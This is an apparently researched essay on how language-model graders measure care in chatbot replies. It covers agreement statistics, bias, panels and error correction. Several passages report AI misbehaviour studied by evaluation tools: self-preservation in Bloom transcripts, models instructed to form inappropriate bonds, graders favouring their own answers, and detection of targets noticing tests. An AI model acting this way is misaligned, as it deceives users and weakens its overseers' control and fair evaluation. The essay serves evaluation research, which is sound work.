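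The researchers also tested Bloom without human labels. They gave a Claude model hidden instructions to behave in one of ten odd ways, such as forming inappropriate emotional bonds with users, and checked whether Bloom scored it higher than the same model without the instructions. It did for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, but the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. This is good evidence that Bloom detects a behaviour when a model has been deliberately instructed to show it, but differences between two ordinary chatbots are likely to be smaller.

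### Labels from the developer of the winning models

Anthropic's models agreed best with the labels, which Anthropic's researchers had written. One reason, according to Gupta and colleagues, is that they had refined the prompt on the failures of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which gave those two models an advantage even if the labels were perfect. GPT-5 might have done better with a prompt refined on its own failures.

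The labels could also favour Claude. People who have read hundreds of a model's verdicts while developing a tool may come to judge the behaviour as the model does. Anthropic also trains Claude on its own definitions of behaviours such as sycophancy. Claude's agreement with Anthropic's definition counts as accuracy for a researcher who wants to measure sycophancy that way, but the advantage won't carry over to a researcher who defines it differently.

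Labels from other sources give a rough check on Claude's lead in Bloom. In the much larger comparison by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.875 on a benchmark of mostly objective questions, while GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off, had 0.606. On another benchmark, both had 0.879. Claude's lead in Bloom therefore probably wasn't entirely due to who did the labelling, though the size of the lead may have been.

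### Rankings that change with the benchmark

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 graders from nine developers. They used three sets of paired answers. MT-Bench records which answer human experts preferred, JudgeBench labels answers for objective correctness, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

| Grader | MT-Bench kappa (rank) | JudgeBench kappa (rank) | RewardBench kappa (rank) |
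|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) |

A team that chose Llama 3.3 70B because it ranked fifth on MT-Bench would have picked one of the worst graders of correctness. Part of the change in rankings between MT-Bench and JudgeBench is noise, because all 21 graders fell within 0.14 of one another on MT-Bench, where a tiny difference in kappa can move a model several places. On JudgeBench they were spread over 0.60, so Llama's low rank there reflects a real weakness.

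None of the three benchmarks covers care or deception. If a grader's rank changes this much between preference and correctness, its rank on either is weak evidence of how well it would recognise a dismissive reply. Kumar and colleagues' comparison of three models on empathy is a better starting point, but those models are old.

On MT-Bench, every grader's raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 84.9 per cent of the time but had a kappa of only 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third. Chance agreement at that rate can't explain the whole gap, because correcting 84.9 per cent for it gives a kappa of 0.77.

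The rest probably comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out every pair that the experts called a tie, but kappa apparently includes them. Suppose the experts call a fifth of pairs ties, and a grader never calls a tie but matches the experts on 85 per cent of the other pairs. It then agrees with them on 68 per cent of all pairs. Chance agreement is 40 per cent, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.47. The grader's main fault is that it never calls a tie, and the 85 per cent figure doesn't reflect this. A researcher who needs to know when two replies are equally caring should check for it.

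### Position and length

Like Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never changed its verdict on a rerun but favoured one position. Its test-retest reliability was 0.988, and the share of wins for the answer shown first differed from one half by 0.125. For the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was only 0.002.

Order can affect verdicts even when the difference is zero. If swapping two answers changes a tenth of the verdicts towards the first position and another tenth towards the second, the effects cancel in the total. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when the answers swap places, counts both. The median flip rate was 9 per cent on MT-Bench and 17 per cent on JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 8 per cent on MT-Bench and 25 per cent on JudgeBench. Order seems to matter more when the choice is hard for the grader, as choices between two fairly caring replies often are.

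Researchers can control for position bias by showing the model every pair in both orders and counting a tie when the two verdicts differ, or by having it score each reply on its own. Length bias is harder to control for because length is a property of the reply itself.

The evidence on length looks contradictory. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length of two answers and the grader's choice for all 21 graders. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added harmless padding to answers from LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to fool graders. The resulting bias measured 0.547 for the smallest model they tested and was still about 0.13 for the strongest of the two model families they examined.

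Norman and colleagues' correlation reflects both a grader's bias toward length and the relation between length and quality in the sample. If longer answers are usually better, an accurate grader will choose them more often without any bias. If they are slightly worse, a grader biased toward length can still show a correlation near zero. Yang and colleagues padded answers, which changes their length but not their content, so their study tests for the bias directly. They also used harder pairs. Their result is the safer guide to whether a chatbot could raise its care score by writing more, although neither study graded care.

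Contreras found that graders' ratings of verbosity followed word counts very closely, and some graders may be worse than others. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), length bias differs between model families, so a correction that works for one developer's models may fail for another's. It also reports that bias towards particular formatting styles ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across graders. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a preference for longer responses in three graders but not in a fourth, and warns that a grader's overall agreement with people can hide such preferences.

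### Bigger models, newer models and more reasoning

Yang and colleagues tested what researchers gain by switching to a larger or newer model. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2, using four sets of labelled answers.

| Upgrade | LLMBar | PandaLM | Chatbot Arena | Judge's Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.463 | 0.779 | 0.625 | 0.595 |
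| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 0.678 | 0.769 | 0.688 | 0.530 |

The figures are shares of correct verdicts. The larger model did much better on the pairs designed to fool graders, somewhat better on the preferences of Chatbot Arena's users, and no better on the other two sets. Yang and colleagues tested 18 single steps from one size or release to the next. Only two gave a reliable gain, and both were from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. No MiniMax release was reliably better or worse than the one before it.

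Stronger graders were less biased by the order of the answers. Swapping two answers changed 32 per cent of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts on LLMBar, compared with 12 to 15 per cent for the MiniMax models. M2.7, the newest MiniMax release, was at the upper end of that range.

Norman and colleagues' results suggest that newer models improve more at judging correctness than at judging preference. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606 on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. On MT-Bench, which tests preference, it was 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, came last on MT-Bench, just behind GPT-4o-mini from 2024. Judging care is probably more like judging preference, because there is no right answer for a more capable model to work out.

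A very weak grader is still a bad choice. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, graded emotional-support conversations and rewrote their rubric so that graders could count things instead of forming an impression. Disagreement among the strong graders fell by 85 per cent, but Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, hardly improved. The new rubric may also have made grading easier by changing what was measured, since the features of a supportive reply that can be counted are not always the ones that show care.

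A study from a different field gives no reason to think that a newer model is automatically a better judge. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose the better of two AI safety research proposals, for 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had a confident preference. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests, did about as well as guessing. The intervals are about ten points either way, which is too wide to rank the models. A reader of *TASTE* also objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 used few tokens and no web search.

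There is little evidence on how reasoning effort affects grading. Gupta and colleagues had graders score 50 transcripts five times each. GPT-5's scores varied much more than the Claude models' did, especially without extended reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed a score. More reasoning may therefore make an inconsistent grader more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. When Kumar and colleagues had three models reason step by step about whether a person would feel cared for, the models agreed with experts less. Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever they could, so their comparison doesn't test its effect.

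Researchers also have to decide how many qualities to ask about at once. Petri's grader can return 38 scores in a single answer, and earlier scores may influence later ones. A transcript that gets a 9 for deception may then score a few points too high for manipulation. Some researchers who use Petri compared its scores with human annotations of whether the target had noticed it was being tested, and as a result changed the grader to score one quality at a time. They kept the full list for the overall score for concerning behaviour, which is meant to draw on the others. Separate requests cost more, so it is worth grading a labelled sample both ways to see whether they improve agreement with people.

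### Panels that share their errors

A researcher might combine several graders if no single one is good enough. If three graders are each right about 80 per cent of replies and their errors are independent, the majority verdict will be right about 90 per cent of the time. The gain is smaller if all three misgrade some of the same replies, such as a company's warm but empty apologies. If these shared errors cover 15 per cent of replies, and each grader is still right about 80 per cent of the time overall with its other errors independent, the majority verdict will be right about 84 per cent of the time.

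| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each grader is right | 80% | 80% |
| The majority is right | 90% | 84% |
| All three agree | 52% | 86% |
| All three are wrong, when all agree | 1.5% | 17.5% |

The scorers in the second panel agree with each other far more often, but their agreement is far weaker evidence that a grade is correct. A researcher with no human labels would see only the third row and probably prefer the second panel.

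The same thing happens with scores. If each grader's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two graders' errors correlate at $\rho$, the average of $n$ graders has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Averaging over more graders reduces only the part of the error variance that the graders don't share. If the correlation between their errors is $\rho = 0.7$, averaging five graders leaves 76 per cent of a single grader's error variance, and averaging a thousand leaves 70 per cent.

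Correlations that high are realistic when the panel consists of one model run several times. Yang and colleagues estimated correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models on LLMBar and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3. Combining five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent. A formula that accounted for the correlation predicted the accuracy of such panels to within two percentage points.

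A panel of different models works better than repeated runs of one model. In Huang and colleagues' study, the variation between graders from different families was about fifteen times the variation between two runs of the same grader, so rerunning one model would not have addressed most of the disagreement. But different models also share errors, and Yang and colleagues' mixed panels did worse than they would have if their members' errors had been independent, perhaps because every member had the same prompt.

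*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared panels of graders with their most accurate member. The middle verdict of three language models was not reliably better than the best single grader on any of the datasets, and adding a decision model as a fourth grader, in two versions, didn't change this. That is a demanding standard, because a researcher rarely knows beforehand which grader will be best, and a panel at least protects against picking the worst. More worryingly, in 82 of the 83 cases where the decision model was confidently wrong, the three language models' middle verdict was the same wrong answer. Some of the labels for those cases may be mistaken, but where the labels are correct, a panel gives no protection.

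*JuryProbe* (2026) addresses the problem for factual claims by estimating when a panel is likely to miss the same errors, then checking the claims the panel accepts against sources. Expressed care can't be checked against a source, so the equivalent would be to have a person read the texts.

Huang and colleagues make the strongest case for relying on agreement between models. They argue that people's ratings of emotional support are too inconsistent to serve as a standard, with a correlation of only about 0.45 between raters. In their view, researchers can instead trust an instrument if independent graders agree, the findings recur with other graders, and the instrument reproduces a known ordering of models. Their graders, drawn from five model families, agreed with one another at a correlation of 0.84.

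The panel's scores correlated with people's ratings of real support conversations at only about 0.40, or 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings properly. Many people had given top marks, which lowers any correlation. Inconsistent raters can't fully explain the result, because by the ceiling derived earlier, a perfect grader would still correlate with a single rater at √0.45, or about 0.67. The graders may have been consistently measuring something real but slightly different from what the people were rating. Huang and colleagues accept that their tests don't replace a trial in which people use the same rubric.

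### Graders that prefer their own answers

A grader's errors may also favour its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then each ranked all eight answers. Every model, including those with some of the weakest answers, ranked its own answer higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average (interval 1.18 to 1.26). The effect did not depend on telling the models who wrote each answer, and neither the quality of the answers nor their position explained it.

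A model may also rank its own answer first because it applies the same standard when writing and grading, rather than because it favors its own work. For example, a model that rates short, cautious answers highest will tend to write one and then rank it first. Its preference is consistent, and might even be right where those of the other seven models are wrong. The effect on a comparison between chatbots is the same in either case, because the answers are judged by one competitor's criteria.

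When all eight models vote, each model's vote for itself improves its average rank by only about 0.15 places, and all eight gain a similar amount. If one of the competing models is the only grader, it alone gains, by the full 1.22 places.

Graders can also favour models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which tests for this preference, cites earlier findings of it even when graders work from a rubric. It also stresses that a grader may prefer its family's answers because they are better. Any estimate has to separate favouritism from real differences in quality, for example by using tasks with verifiable answers or by comparing the grader with others on the same texts.

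A grader might also favour models that learned from its writing. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o both to write the warm responses that models were trained on and to grade those models' empathy. Some of the gain in empathy could therefore come from GPT-4o giving higher scores to its own style. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested five graders of an AI coach for dental hygiene students for this bias and for favouritism towards a grader's own model family, and detected neither. Its student models were small and its test covered one narrow task, so a modest bias elsewhere remains quite possible.

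In Bloom's published results, Claude Opus 4.1 ran every stage, including the grading, for 16 models from several developers. The Claude models had the lowest rates of bad behaviour overall, which raises the suspicion that the grader favoured its own family. The details don't fit simple favouritism, though. Opus 4.1 reported self-preservation in 85 per cent of its own transcripts, close to the 87 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and delusional sycophancy in only 2 per cent of those from Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese competitor. A subtler bias could still be present, and regrading the same transcripts with a model from another developer would be an easy way to look for it.

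Bloom also measured how often Claude models favoured themselves in decisions where one option was labelled as theirs. Claude Sonnet 4 did so less when it reasoned for longer, mostly because it noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. Declining is honest, but it wouldn't help with unlabelled replies, and researchers would have to decide how to handle the missing verdicts.

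### Choosing a scorer model

A researcher choosing a scorer can start with perhaps four or five candidates from different developers, including at least one unrelated to any chatbot under study. One candidate could be a specialised empathy classifier. Shi and colleagues note that earlier classifiers of this kind, trained on single datasets, were sensitive to domain, format and scale, so a specialised classifier needs the same testing on the researcher's own texts as any general model.

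Some candidates will fail checks that don't require anyone to label a text. DeShong and colleagues first look for missing scores, scores off the scale, and graders that give every text the same score. The researcher can then run each candidate several times, swap the order of any pairs, add padding, and make trivial changes to the prompt to see whether the results change. Choi and colleagues also test consistency first, and compare a grader with people only if it passes. These tests have to be run on the quality being graded, because consistency on one quality doesn't guarantee consistency on another. In Choi and colleagues' study, small prompt changes barely affected GPT-4o's measurements of summary relevance, but affected its measurements of coherence well beyond the limit they had set.

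DeShong and colleagues also compare local graders with commercial ones, and keep a local grader if they can't detect a difference. This rule is easy to pass when the sample is too small to reveal differences. It also favors local graders that make the same errors as the commercial ones. They state that graders can agree and all be inaccurate, and that only experts who grade without seeing the models' scores can validate a grader. They had not yet done this validation.

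Human labels are the main expense. They should come from the same kind of text that the grader will score and include many difficult cases: warm words without care, care in plain words, and replies that politely dismiss a feeling. The researcher uses one part of the labels to adjust prompts and choose between candidates, putting equal effort into each candidate's prompt. The researcher sets the other part aside until a single grader is left, then uses it alone to calculate the published agreement. Agreement on the labels used to choose the grader would overstate its accuracy, because that grader may have scored best partly by luck.

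A hundred labelled texts are usually enough to identify a bad grader, but not to tell which of two good ones is better. Suppose two graders disagree on a fifth of the texts, with only the first right on 12 per cent of all texts and only the second right on 8 per cent. The first is four percentage points more accurate, but it would typically take about 480 labelled texts for that difference to reach significance. With fewer labels, it makes more sense to treat the two as equal and choose by the kind of mistake they make. For someone looking for uncaring replies, a grader that misses few of them is more useful than one with a slightly higher kappa. The same labels can be used to estimate the error rates needed to correct the study's results.

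A study should report a figure for its scorer model that suits how it uses the scores, whether to count replies above a threshold or to rank chatbots. Beside that figure, it should report how well two people agree on the same texts.

The researcher then fixes the exact version of the model, not just its name, along with the prompt, the rubric, the settings and the program that extracts scores from the model's answers. Researchers usually pay too little attention to that program. When Yang and colleagues had pairs of models debate their verdicts, accuracy rose by as much as 32 points. But whenever the program couldn't read a first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and nobody had logged how often that happened, so they conclude that they can't attribute the gain to the debate. If they had saved every raw answer, they could have determined whether the debate caused it.

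Changing any of these parts makes a new grader, which has to be tested against the held-out labels again. Norman and colleagues point out that developers sometimes alter a hosted model without announcing it, so a researcher with a long project should regrade a fixed set of texts every few weeks. If the developer retires the model halfway through, the replacement should also score a few hundred of the old texts. Without that overlap, the researcher couldn't tell from the scores alone whether a rise in care between spring and autumn came from the chatbots or from the new grader.

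## How grading errors change a study's result

Even a grader that doesn't change during a study can produce the wrong result, because its errors on individual replies may not cancel out. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies, 100 of which lack care. If the grader catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 900, it flags 125 replies in total, 25 more than the true number.

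| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks care | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Caring | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The grader flags 125 of the 1,000 replies (12.5 per cent) as uncaring, although the true figure is 10 per cent. Of those flags, 45 (36 per cent) are false. The grader rarely mislabels a caring reply, but caring replies outnumber uncaring ones nine to one, so even a low error rate produces many false flags. A researcher who read the flagged replies to learn what uncaring replies look like would be learning partly from caring ones.

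With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel only if 20 per cent of replies lack care. The grader overcounts uncaring replies when the true rate is lower than that and undercounts them when it is higher. At a true rate of 40 per cent, it reports 35 per cent. If the chatbot's true rate rose from 10 per cent to 40 per cent, the study would show a rise of 22.5 points instead of 30.

### Recovering the true rate

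Let $\theta$ be the true share of replies that lack care, $s$ the share of those that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of caring replies that it wrongly flags. The reported share $p$ is then

$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta) = f + (s-f)\,\theta$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.125-0.05}{0.80-0.05} = 0.10$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model graders.

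The correction works only if the grader flags uncaring replies more often than caring ones. The difference $s-f$, known as Youden's J, is 0.75 here. The closer it is to zero, the more dividing by it magnifies any error in the other figures.

The researcher also has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from replies that people have labelled, and the correction is accurate only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on the replies under study. A labelled set of deliberately difficult cases is useful for choosing a grader, but it will probably overstate its error rates on ordinary replies. If the researcher used such a set and estimated $f$ at 8 per cent instead of 5, the corrected figure would be about 6 per cent, which is further from the truth than the raw 12.5.

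Finally, the correction treats the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that the human labelers agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. In a study of care, the formula can therefore estimate only the share of replies that those labelers would have called uncaring under that rule.

### Two equal chatbots that look different

Suppose a second chatbot also writes uncaring replies 10 per cent of the time, but in a plainer style. The grader still catches 80 per cent of the uncaring replies, but because it takes warm wording as a sign of care, it wrongly flags 15 per cent of the caring ones. The measured rate of uncaring replies is then 8 + 13.5 = 21.5 per cent. The second chatbot looks 9 points worse than the first, though they are equally caring.

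Grading more replies makes this worse, in a sense. The 95 per cent interval for the difference would typically look like this:

| Replies graded from each chatbot | Interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| 100 | −1.3 to 19.3 points |
| 1,000 | 5.7 to 12.3 points |
| 10,000 | 8.0 to 10.0 points |

A larger sample reduces random sampling error, but it doesn't reduce the grader's error on plain replies, because that error is consistent across the sample. With 100 replies, the researcher would probably have correctly reported no clear difference, but with 10,000 they would be almost certain of a difference that doesn't exist.

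Correcting both chatbots with the first one's error rates widens the false gap from 9 points to 12, because the second chatbot's rate becomes (0.215 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 22 per cent. With the second chatbot's own error rates, the formula gives (0.215 − 0.15) / 0.65, or 10 per cent. The researcher therefore needs human labels for each system in the comparison.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure in real data. Mistral Large graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

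| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |

The first two methods put the wrong model ahead with false confidence. Using separate error rates for each model removed that confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful because the grader could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's answers).

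Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can create a false lead, even when a check finds no significant difference between the models' error rates. On the maths questions, J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and the interval for the difference included zero. The shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points, although the two models were practically tied.

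### Combining many model grades with a few human ratings

If people have rated a random sample of a chatbot's own replies, the researcher doesn't need to estimate $s$ and $f$ at all. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes the usual choice as one between a small human sample, which is unbiased but noisy, and a mass of model grades, which is precise but biased. Prediction-powered inference uses both:

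$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the rate that people find in the sample, $\hat p_{\text{sample}}$ is the grader's rate on the same sample, and $\hat p_{\text{rest}}$ is its rate on all the other replies. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the grader.

Suppose the grader flags 12.5 per cent of 10,000 replies from the first chatbot. People rate another 200 replies, chosen at random, and find that 26 lack care, or 13 per cent. The grader flags 30 of those 200, or 15 per cent. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 13 + (12.5 − 15), or 10.5 per cent. The grader's higher rate on the 200 suggests that they included slightly more uncaring replies than usual, so the formula lowers the human figure. The grader's tendency to flag too much affects both its rates equally and cancels out in the subtraction. The same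 formula works for average scores on a 1-to-5 scale, where it removes the grader's leniency.

A refinement, PPI++, picks the $\lambda$ that makes the estimate vary least from sample to sample. That is about 0.6 for the first chatbot and 0.35 for the second, whose grades are less informative. On this particular sample it gives 11.5 per cent, which is further from the truth, but over many samples it does better. These are the approximate margins of error with 200 human ratings and 10,000 other replies:

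| Method | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | ±4.2 points | ±4.2 points |
| Correction with estimated error rates | ±4.6 points | ±7.8 points |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | ±3.6 points | ±5.3 points |
| Prediction-powered, tuned $\lambda$ | ±3.1 points | ±3.7 points |

For the second chatbot, two of the three methods that use the grader give less precise estimates than ignoring its grades. Lee and colleagues report a similar result for their own correction. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, improved on human labels alone. By their formula, a grader that is equally accurate on both kinds of label must be right at least 85 per cent of the time before the correction can help.

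Tuned prediction-powered inference avoids that loss when the labelled sample is reasonably large, but the gain is often small. If the grader's labels and people's labels correlate at $\rho$, the grades can remove at most $\rho^2$ of the variance. For the first chatbot $\rho$ is 0.68, so 200 human ratings combined with the grades can be at most as precise as about 370 human ratings alone. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences between two answers in 68.34 per cent of 39,716 comparisons. If the model and the people each chose the first answer about half the time, that is a correlation of 0.37, and 200 ratings can be at most as precise as about 230.

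The human sample must also be random. Suppose the researcher instead builds a labelled set in which half the replies lack care. The grader would flag 42.5 per cent of that set, and with $\lambda = 1$ the formula would give 12.5 + (50 − 42.5), or 20 per cent, twice the true rate. The correction with error rates would still give 10 per cent if the grader had the same error rates on both sets. Using earlier results to choose which replies to label also invalidates the usual method, though *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes extensions that allow it.

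Even a suitable estimator can't make up for a very poor grader. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ ranked the right model first but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. The true lead was 4.8 points, outside that interval. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the estimator with the nicest result.

### Testing whether a model can replace a human rater

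Many researchers would rather use a model in place of human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether this is justified. At least three people label the same texts, usually 50 to 100. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, for each text, whether that person's label or the model's agrees better with the others' labels. A tie counts for both. The researcher repeats this for each person, and the model passes if it compares well enough with at least half of them.

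"Holds up" allows for some inferiority, because models are cheaper than people. Suppose that on 100 replies Ann does better on 18, the model does better on 12, and they tie on 70. Ann leads by 0.06. The test asks whether her lead is reliably smaller than an allowance $\varepsilon$:

$$t = \frac{0.06 - \varepsilon}{0.547/\sqrt{100}}$$

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 if the raters are experts and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. With 0.2, $t$ is −2.6 and the model may replace Ann, but with 0.1, $t$ is −0.7 and it may not. So the same labels justify replacing an expert but not a crowd worker. This is defensible as a judgement about cost, but a model that "passed" was not necessarily as good as the human raters.

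One of their ten datasets covered emotional support that language models had given to queer young people, which four experts rated. Overall, GPT-4o passed the comparison with three of the four experts. Results were much more mixed on the ten separate qualities. All six models passed on sensitivity, but only one or two passed on each of five others, and none passed on the remaining four. The models often failed on qualities that required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. All of the models date from 2024, so the pattern of failures is more useful than the pass rates.

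An uneven mix of labels can also let a poor grader pass the test, much as it inflates raw agreement. When people rated the consistency of summaries, they gave a 5 in 89 per cent of cases. Mistral's small model also gave mostly 5s and was the only model to pass on consistency, although its scores over the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, which a study of uncaring replies would need.

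*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to datasets in which different people label different texts. The test draws three human labels per text, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement among the three drops by more than a small allowance. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with an ordinary prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. Results depended most on the task. Every model passed on opinions in restaurant reviews, but none passed on the Loneliness dataset, where the human raters agreed almost perfectly.

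Neither test can detect an error that the model shares with its human raters. Both can also miss errors that differ between the systems being graded. The grader in the two-chatbot example labels 89 per cent of all the replies correctly, so it could outperform a person who is right 85 per cent of the time on both chatbots. It would still create the false gap of 9 points, though, and the person would not. Omar and colleagues found a comparable problem with groups of raters. Four models passed on a set of conversations about safety, but three of them failed when only the Latinx raters' labels counted. Running the test separately on each chatbot's replies would be a sensible precaution.

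### Findings that depend on the choice of model or prompt

A researcher can get different findings depending on which of several acceptable graders they use. To measure how often this happens, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models and various prompts. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos express more right-wing economic views than another's. Even with the best models they tried, about 31 per cent of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels.

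Someone who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by choosing the right model and prompt, and the analysis would have looked sound on its own. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 98.1% of the real effects, at least one combination made the effect disappear, and for 68.3%, at least one reversed it.

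The 31 per cent figure is partly a product of the significance threshold. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the conclusions count as different although the evidence is nearly the same. Errors were most common near the threshold, where they approached 70 per cent. This also helps to explain how changing the prompt can barely affect an average score and still change whether a paper reports a finding. In Baumann and colleagues' study, the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1 per cent of the explained variation in risk, far less than the task did. The false gap between the two chatbots is a different problem, because no choice of threshold would remove it.

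Using only 100 human labels kept false positives to about 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended level, but increased the share of real effects missed by as much as 60 percentage points. Similarly, in the table of margins above, removing the bias can leave a wider interval. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

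### Replies to people facing verbal harassment

A study of support after online abuse shows how hard it can be to tell a real difference from a grader's error. In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) collected 3,652 replies to someone who had received one of six abusive comments, from "Get lost" to "You deserve to die". Laypeople wrote 604 of the replies, mental health professionals 648, and four language models 2,400. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 7 on perspective-taking, emotional validation and action orientation.

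In a second experiment, 431 people imagined receiving one of the comments and rated three replies on the same three qualities: one from GPT-4o, one from a professional and one from a layperson.

| Quality | GPT-4o's marks: models / professionals | Gap | People's ratings: GPT-4o / professionals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | 5.86 / 2.64 | 3.22 | 4.95 / 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Emotional validation | 5.92 / 2.44 | 3.48 | 5.25 / 4.07 | 1.18 |
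| Action orientation | 6.82 / 2.74 | 4.08 | 5.22 / 3.61 | 1.61 |

People also preferred the model-written replies, but only about a fifth to two-fifths as much as the grader did. They also reported feeling more heard after GPT-4o's replies (5.43) than after the professionals' (4.15). The result is therefore not entirely a grading mistake.

It is less clear whether GPT-4o got the size of the gap right. The gap was smaller in people's ratings, but some of that difference may come from how people use a questionnaire, since they answered several items per quality and may have avoided the extremes. People also rated only 54 of the 3,652 replies, which the researchers had picked partly because GPT-4o's marks for them were typical of their group. Since that sample wasn't random, people's ratings can't serve as the human part of a prediction-powered estimate for the full set.

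The paper reports an ICC of 0.97 between GPT-4o and 604 people on how serious the abusive comments were. The researchers had chosen three mild comments and three severe ones, and almost anyone would rank "You are a loser" below "I hope you die soon". They report no comparable figure for GPT-4o's marks on how empathic the replies were. They had GPT-4o extract words that fitted each mark, and a word-counting program found related differences in style. Both checks support the claim that the markers were present, which is narrower than the claim that the replies expressed more care.

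In places, Bergner and colleagues say that they measure linguistic markers of empathic listening rather than the listening itself. But the markers favour replies with many specific suggestions, so a friend who offers one good idea and a phone call would score badly. For action orientation, GPT-4o's instructions were to look for specific suggested actions, and the models offered 5.6 coping strategies per reply, compared with 1.3 from people.

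In one reply printed in the paper, a layperson answers a severe comment with "I am always here for you whenever you need someone to talk to." GPT-4o's example includes the line "there are people who care about you", recommends reporting and blocking the sender, and drafts an answer that ends by wishing the sender kindness. GPT-4o gives more advice, but only the layperson promises to do anything, and many readers would call the layperson's reply more caring.

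GPT-4o also graded some of its own replies. The other three models showed much the same pattern, so a preference for its own writing can't explain the whole gap, but a preference for a style all four share might. Controlling for length didn't change the results, so length alone is an unlikely explanation.

The most useful addition would be to have people rate a random sample of replies from each group of writers, say 200 per group, answering the same questions as GPT-4o without knowing who wrote each reply. The researchers could then estimate the grader's error separately for professionals, laypeople and models, and correct each group's average.

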